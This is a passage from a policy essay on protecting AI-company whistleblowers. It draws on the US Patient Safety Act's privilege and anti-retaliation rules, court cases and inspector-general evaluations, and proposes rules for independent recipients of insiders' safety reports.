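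The act makes "patient safety work product" privileged. This includes reports that a hospital prepares for and sends to a PSO, the PSO's own analyses, and material revealing that someone made a report. Courts and agencies normally cannot demand any of it, and nobody can use it as evidence in a civil case. Medical records and other original documents are not privileged, even if the hospital sends the PSO a copy. If a nurse reports through this system that a surgeon skipped a safety check, the patient's lawyer can obtain the patient's chart but not the nurse's report.

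The privilege has three main exceptions. A judge can release material for a criminal case after reading it privately and finding that it contains important evidence of a crime and that this evidence is not reasonably available elsewhere. The material can also be disclosed if every provider identified in it agrees. Someone who sues over retaliation can use it as far as the case requires.

A hospital may not dismiss people, refuse to promote them or withhold benefits because they reported information in good faith, either directly to a PSO or to the hospital to pass on to one. They can sue to recover their job, back pay and benefits. Unlike most laws that protect AI employees, the act does not require the person reporting to suspect a violation of law or a catastrophe.

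The act provides only two of the four protections. It gives the nurse no immunity if her employer sues her for breaking a confidentiality agreement. It also leaves people free to sue a PSO, and one of the limits on what a PSO must disclose does not apply in such a lawsuit. These gaps matter less in medicine because hospitals usually send the reports themselves, under contracts they have signed, whereas an AI developer would probably not have agreed to the engineer's report.

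The privilege would also have to protect the engineer from her own employer, whereas in medicine it mainly protects hospitals from patients' lawyers.

### What evaluations and courts found

Two evaluations by the department's inspector general (HHS OIG) suggest that hospitals value PSOs but do not fully trust the law. HHS OIG's *Patient Safety Organizations* (2019) reports a survey of 600 randomly chosen hospitals, 79% of which replied. More than half worked with a PSO. Of those, 80% thought its advice had helped prevent further incidents, but about a quarter found uncertainty about the legal protections challenging.

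HHS OIG's *The Patient Safety Organization Program* (2025) is more critical. The department had listed 108 PSOs by 2023, but few contributed to the national database meant to let all hospitals learn from one another's mistakes. The database received 200,110 reports in 2022, while one PSO told the evaluators that it collects 500,000 a year. Some hospitals feared that the government would punish them for what they shared, and others stayed out of the program because they doubted that the privilege would hold up in court. The share of hospitalized Medicare patients who suffered harm fell only from 27% to 25% between 2008 and 2018, though nobody knows what it would have been without the program.

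Both evaluations relied on information from hospitals, patient safety organizations (PSOs) and officials, and the 2025 one also drew on outside experts. Neither included a survey of the nurses and doctors who make reports, so they don't show whether the ban on retaliation works.

Hospitals have reason to be unsure what the privilege covers, because courts disagree. In a Florida malpractice case, a trial court ordered a hospital to hand over an employee's report of a safety incident. An appeals court reversed the order, and Nordby (2022), in *Tallahassee Memorial v Wiles*, explained that the federal privilege overrides the state constitution's right to such records. The appeals court considered the issue important enough to refer to the Florida Supreme Court.

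In another Florida case, an employer used the privilege against a former employee. Tara Loux, a doctor, sued the hospital group BayCare for employment discrimination and asked for its quality files. The trial judge required BayCare to show that it had created or kept the files for the "sole purpose" of reporting to a PSO, according to the opinion on FindLaw. A federal appeals court rejected that test in May 2024 (Brasher, 2024). The trial judge then read the files privately and ruled that BayCare could withhold them, as Bloomberg Law's *Florida Doctor Denied Access to Hospital’s Patient Safety Data* (2024) reported. The act's exception for retaliation covers people punished for reporting to a PSO, but Loux was claiming discrimination.

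Patient advocates told HHS OIG that some hospitals may report incidents to a PSO just to keep patients and their families from learning about them. An AI developer could misuse a badly written privilege in the same way, by sending its embarrassing test reviews to a friendly nonprofit.

### A similar law for AI

Congress or a state could adapt the Patient Safety Act to AI with rules like these:

1. A public agency keeps a list of independent recipients. Nonprofits, legal-aid groups, universities and outside evaluators can apply if no AI developer controls them and they disclose any money or contracts they have from one.
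2. A listed organization needs staff who have tested advanced models, access to a lawyer, and computer systems that outside specialists have tried to break into. It applies again every three years, and the agency cannot remove it without a hearing.
3. Employees, contractors and the staff of outside evaluators may report anything they reasonably believe shows a violation of law or a substantial and specific danger to public health, public safety or national security.
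4. A developer may not punish or sue people for such a report if they include no more confidential detail than the recipient needs to understand the problem. No contract can take this right away.
5. Nobody can force the recipient to hand over a report, or its notes on one, unless the insider agrees. A judge can make an exception for a serious crime after reading the material privately. The company's own documents do not become privileged.
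6. Nobody can sue the recipient or its experts for receiving a report, assessing it or passing it to the authorities in good faith. They remain liable if they leak it carelessly or publish a trade secret.
7. The recipient acknowledges each report within seven days and publishes yearly figures on how many it received and what happened to them.

Under these rules, the engineer could describe the skipped test to a listed organization even if she wasn't sure the company had broken a law. She would still need some reason to think the release was dangerous, such as the model's results on similar tests.

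The third rule covers evaluators' staff because they may see things that the developer's employees miss or cannot report. Gitau and colleagues point out that a researcher at an evaluation organization might discover that a developer had published only its favorable results. The federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act would probably not protect that researcher from the developer, because the researcher works for someone else. Gitau and colleagues would therefore cover anyone who has access to a non-public AI system under a written agreement.

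Narrow definitions have weakened whistleblower laws before. Two senators complained that the Department of Labor had dismissed more than 1,000 of the first 1,600 whistleblower cases under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, many because the person worked for a private subsidiary of a public company. Congress extended the law to subsidiaries in 2010.

The fourth rule would need a serious penalty. Gitau and colleagues suggest a fine of up to 1% of a company's worldwide revenue for each violation. For a company that takes in $500 million a year, that would be up to $5 million, compared with at most $10,000 for breaking the whistleblower rules in California's SB 53. Ganz and Koch also want the law to protect "duty speech", meaning warnings given as part of someone's job. Otherwise a company could argue that a safety researcher who reported a danger was only doing her job and was not a whistleblower.

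The agency might be able to draw part of its list from government-approved safety reviewers. In September 2026 OpenAI endorsed a plan to make AI companies submit their technology to outside safety reviews, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*. If such a plan became law, the government would presumably need to decide who was qualified to do the reviews, and approved reviewers could then apply to receive employees' reports. But these reviewers would depend on developers for income, so the list should also include organizations that do not.

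### Weights, dangerous details and classified information

A nonprofit should never receive some kinds of material. An employee can report that a test is missing without copying the model's weights, so the law could exclude weights completely. If the recipient needed to examine the model, it could ask the developer or a government laboratory for supervised access.

Dangerous technical details call for more judgment. Suppose an insider has a transcript of a model giving correct instructions for making a nerve agent. She could tell the recipient what kind of weapon the transcript concerns, how complete the instructions seemed and where the company keeps the file. The recipient could then help her take the transcript itself to a government body that can store it safely.

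Classified information would have to go to an official with the right clearance, such as an inspector general. The recipient could help the insider find that official and a lawyer with a clearance without hearing the information itself.

The agency could require recipients to protect ordinary trade secrets with the precautions that some evaluators already take. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) explains that only the researchers directly involved know about a non-public model or which developer they are working with, and that they discuss it by codename. METR also tells its staff to base comments about AI developers only on public information. A recipient of insiders' reports would need a similar rule, with an exception for warning the authorities.

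### LawAI's advice

Most of these rules agree with the Institute for Law & AI's (LawAI) advice to legislators. LawAI recommends protecting reports of any "substantial and specific" danger, because a list of particular disasters will leave some out. Its example is a model that can guide terrorists in using conventional explosives. An employee who reported this would probably have had no protection under the early version of SB 53, even if the company had lied about its test results.

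LawAI also warns that a ban on company policies that prevent whistleblowing may not cover a confidentiality agreement with one employee. It prefers the wording of a federal securities law, under which no agreement can waive a whistleblower's rights. Bullock and Arnold of LawAI add that protection should not depend on whether a company broke its own policy, because such a condition would give companies a reason to write weaker policies. SB 53 carries some of this risk, because the engineer's best legal argument is that her company broke a promise in its safety framework, and the company could remove that promise next year.

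LawAI instead wants reports to go to a government office or hotline, preferably at an agency that already handles sensitive information about AI. It argues that if a law protected every disclosure, a company could obtain a competitor's secrets just by hiring one of the competitor's employees. Disclosing a model's dangerous abilities could also help criminals or foreign governments reproduce them.

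A government office would be simpler to set up, because the federal trade secret immunity already covers reports to officials. But it would not help employees who distrust the government or who want advice before making an official report. Legislators could allow reports to both a government office and private recipients, and have the office check the recipients and take over cases that need an investigation.

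Gitau and colleagues would protect employees who go public when other channels have failed or the danger is imminent and serious. Ganz and Koch both worked on that proposal, but their own guide, published the same month, advises American legislators against protecting public disclosure because there is no precedent for it in the United States. The guide covers reports to managers, officials and members of Congress, but not to nonprofits. Protecting reports to a listed recipient would be a compromise between these positions, and the Patient Safety Act provides an American precedent.

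### Leaks, campaigns and hidden evidence

Companies could object that a nonprofit is easier to break into than a government office or an AI developer. OnLabor's *The Fight to Protect AI Whistleblowers* describes a significant trade-off between useful disclosures and trade secrets. That trade-off gets harder to manage as the number of recipients grows. A foreign intelligence service seeking information about several developers' unreleased models might find it convenient to attack one small organization that held reports about all of them.

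Limiting what recipients may hold would reduce this risk, since someone who stole the engineer's report would learn about a missing test but not how to build the model. But a description of a new model's abilities could still interest a competitor. The Patient Safety Act's maximum fine for a knowing or reckless disclosure is $10,000. That would deter few people from selling information worth millions, so an AI law would need a larger fine.

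Another objection is that activists could abuse the protections. A group that wants to stop a company from building more capable models might encourage employees to report anything embarrassing, then use the reports in its campaign. The Patient Safety Act partly addresses this problem for PSOs that belong to a larger organization. It requires them to keep their files separate from the rest of the organization and to have a mission that doesn't conflict with the larger organization's interests.

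Applying that rule to AI would exclude some of the groups that insiders can turn to now, at least in their present form. LASST campaigned against OpenAI's restructuring, and AIWI lobbies for whistleblower laws. They could set up separate organizations with their own staff and boards, but a small nonprofit may not be able to afford the duplication. A ban on using reports in campaigns would be cheaper but harder to enforce.

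The objection that privilege hides evidence is the most serious, because it has already happened to Loux. An AI law could reduce the problem by giving the privilege to the insider, so that the company could not invoke it. A court could still order the company to produce the empty results folder and the message about the release date. If the engineer sued for retaliation, she would have to show the company the relevant parts of her report, since it could not fairly defend itself against a document it had not read. Some evidence would still be lost, because a person injured by the model could not learn from the nonprofit that an employee had warned about it unless the employee agreed.

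### What a company could promise without a new law

A developer could provide some of these protections immediately by naming an independent organization in its employment contracts. It would permit current and former workers to describe safety concerns to that organization, and promise not to dismiss, sue or try to identify anyone who did. That permission would make it hard for the company to argue that the engineer had broken her confidentiality agreement or stolen a trade secret. Many software companies make a similar promise, often called a safe harbor, to outside researchers who report security flaws in good faith.

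If the promise appears only in a policy on the company's website, the company can change it, and a court may decide that it was never part of the engineer's contract. OpenAI's promise to give outside evaluators "employee-like access" was similarly informal. Huo (2026) writes in *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* that by November 2026 the company's pilot program appeared to be much more restrictive.

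A signed amendment to each employee's contract would be much stronger. It could state that the company cannot withdraw its permission for reports already made. It could also set compensation in advance, for example by letting all of an employee's equity vest immediately if the company fired her for a report. The company could also sign a contract with the recipient, promising not to sue it or subpoena its files, and let employees enforce that contract too. In Britain, naming the organization in the company's whistleblowing procedure would also give employees legal protection.

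Companies may not want to bind themselves this firmly, and when AIWI asked one of them to publish its policy, the company responded with a cease-and-desist letter. But employees who could turn to an outside organization would have less reason to go to the press.

Even a carefully written contract binds only those who sign it. The company can promise not to demand the nonprofit's files, but that promise does not make them privileged. If shareholders sued the company over the release of the untested model, their lawyers could subpoena the nonprofit, and the company and the other parties might then read the engineer's report.
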